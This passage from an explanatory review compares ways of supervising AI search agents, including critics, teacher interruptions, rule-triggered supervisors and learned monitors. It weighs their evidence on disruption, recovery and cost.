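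The method also takes more compute than the critic's size suggests, because the stronger agent has to write ten actions at every step instead of one, although it can read the record once for all ten.

In the full Re²Search++ system, Xiong and colleagues also use the same comparisons to train the agent itself to favour the preferred actions, a method called direct preference optimization. This training raised the agent's F1 by an average of 3.92% without any critic. With the critic added, the system found more of the necessary documents than agents trained only on final answers, such as Search-R1, and did better on a set of questions unlike those in its training. These results support reviewing searches one by one, but they don't show how much the critic contributed.

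### Less disruption, more recovery or lower cost

| Design | Was the supervisor weaker in any test? | Disruption | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher chooses when to interrupt | No | About 0.11 | About 0.40, with the solution in hand | Not reported |
| Rules call the supervisor | No | Not reported | Not reported | 30% fewer tokens, 37% more time |
| Monitor learns where help pays | No | Limited by the threshold | Higher on ALFWorld, less certain elsewhere | Extra agent steps after each message |
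| Critic chooses between actions | Yes, but it learned from GPT-4o | Not reported | Not reported separately | Ten proposed actions per step |

The learned monitor has the best evidence for reducing disruption, because its threshold directly limits how many successful runs it disturbs. Such a limit would also be useful with a weaker supervisor. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and the supervisor interrupts at most 10% of the runs that would succeed. Even if every such interruption spoiled the answer, the supervisor would need a recovery rate of only 0.23 to break even. If a third of them did, it would need about 0.08. A team can set the limit by counting objections on questions with known answers, though the share of successful runs interrupted may be somewhat higher on new questions. Teo and colleagues' informed teachers disrupted even less, but they knew whether each answer was right.

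Information that the agent lacked raised recovery. This was the solution in Teo and colleagues' experiment and a record of past failures in Li and colleagues' experiment. A weak supervisor won't have the solution, so the record of failures is more promising. The critic in Re²Search++ improved overall accuracy, so it probably raises recovery too, but some of the improvement may come from avoiding bad searches.

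SupervisorAgent has only been shown to save money, but its filter could still be useful in front of a weak supervisor, because calling the supervisor rarely gives it few chances to object to good work. For a search agent, the filter's rules would need to cover more than errors, repetition and length. For example, the program could call the supervisor whenever a page's title matches the name in the query but the page lacks a key word from the question, such as "architect".
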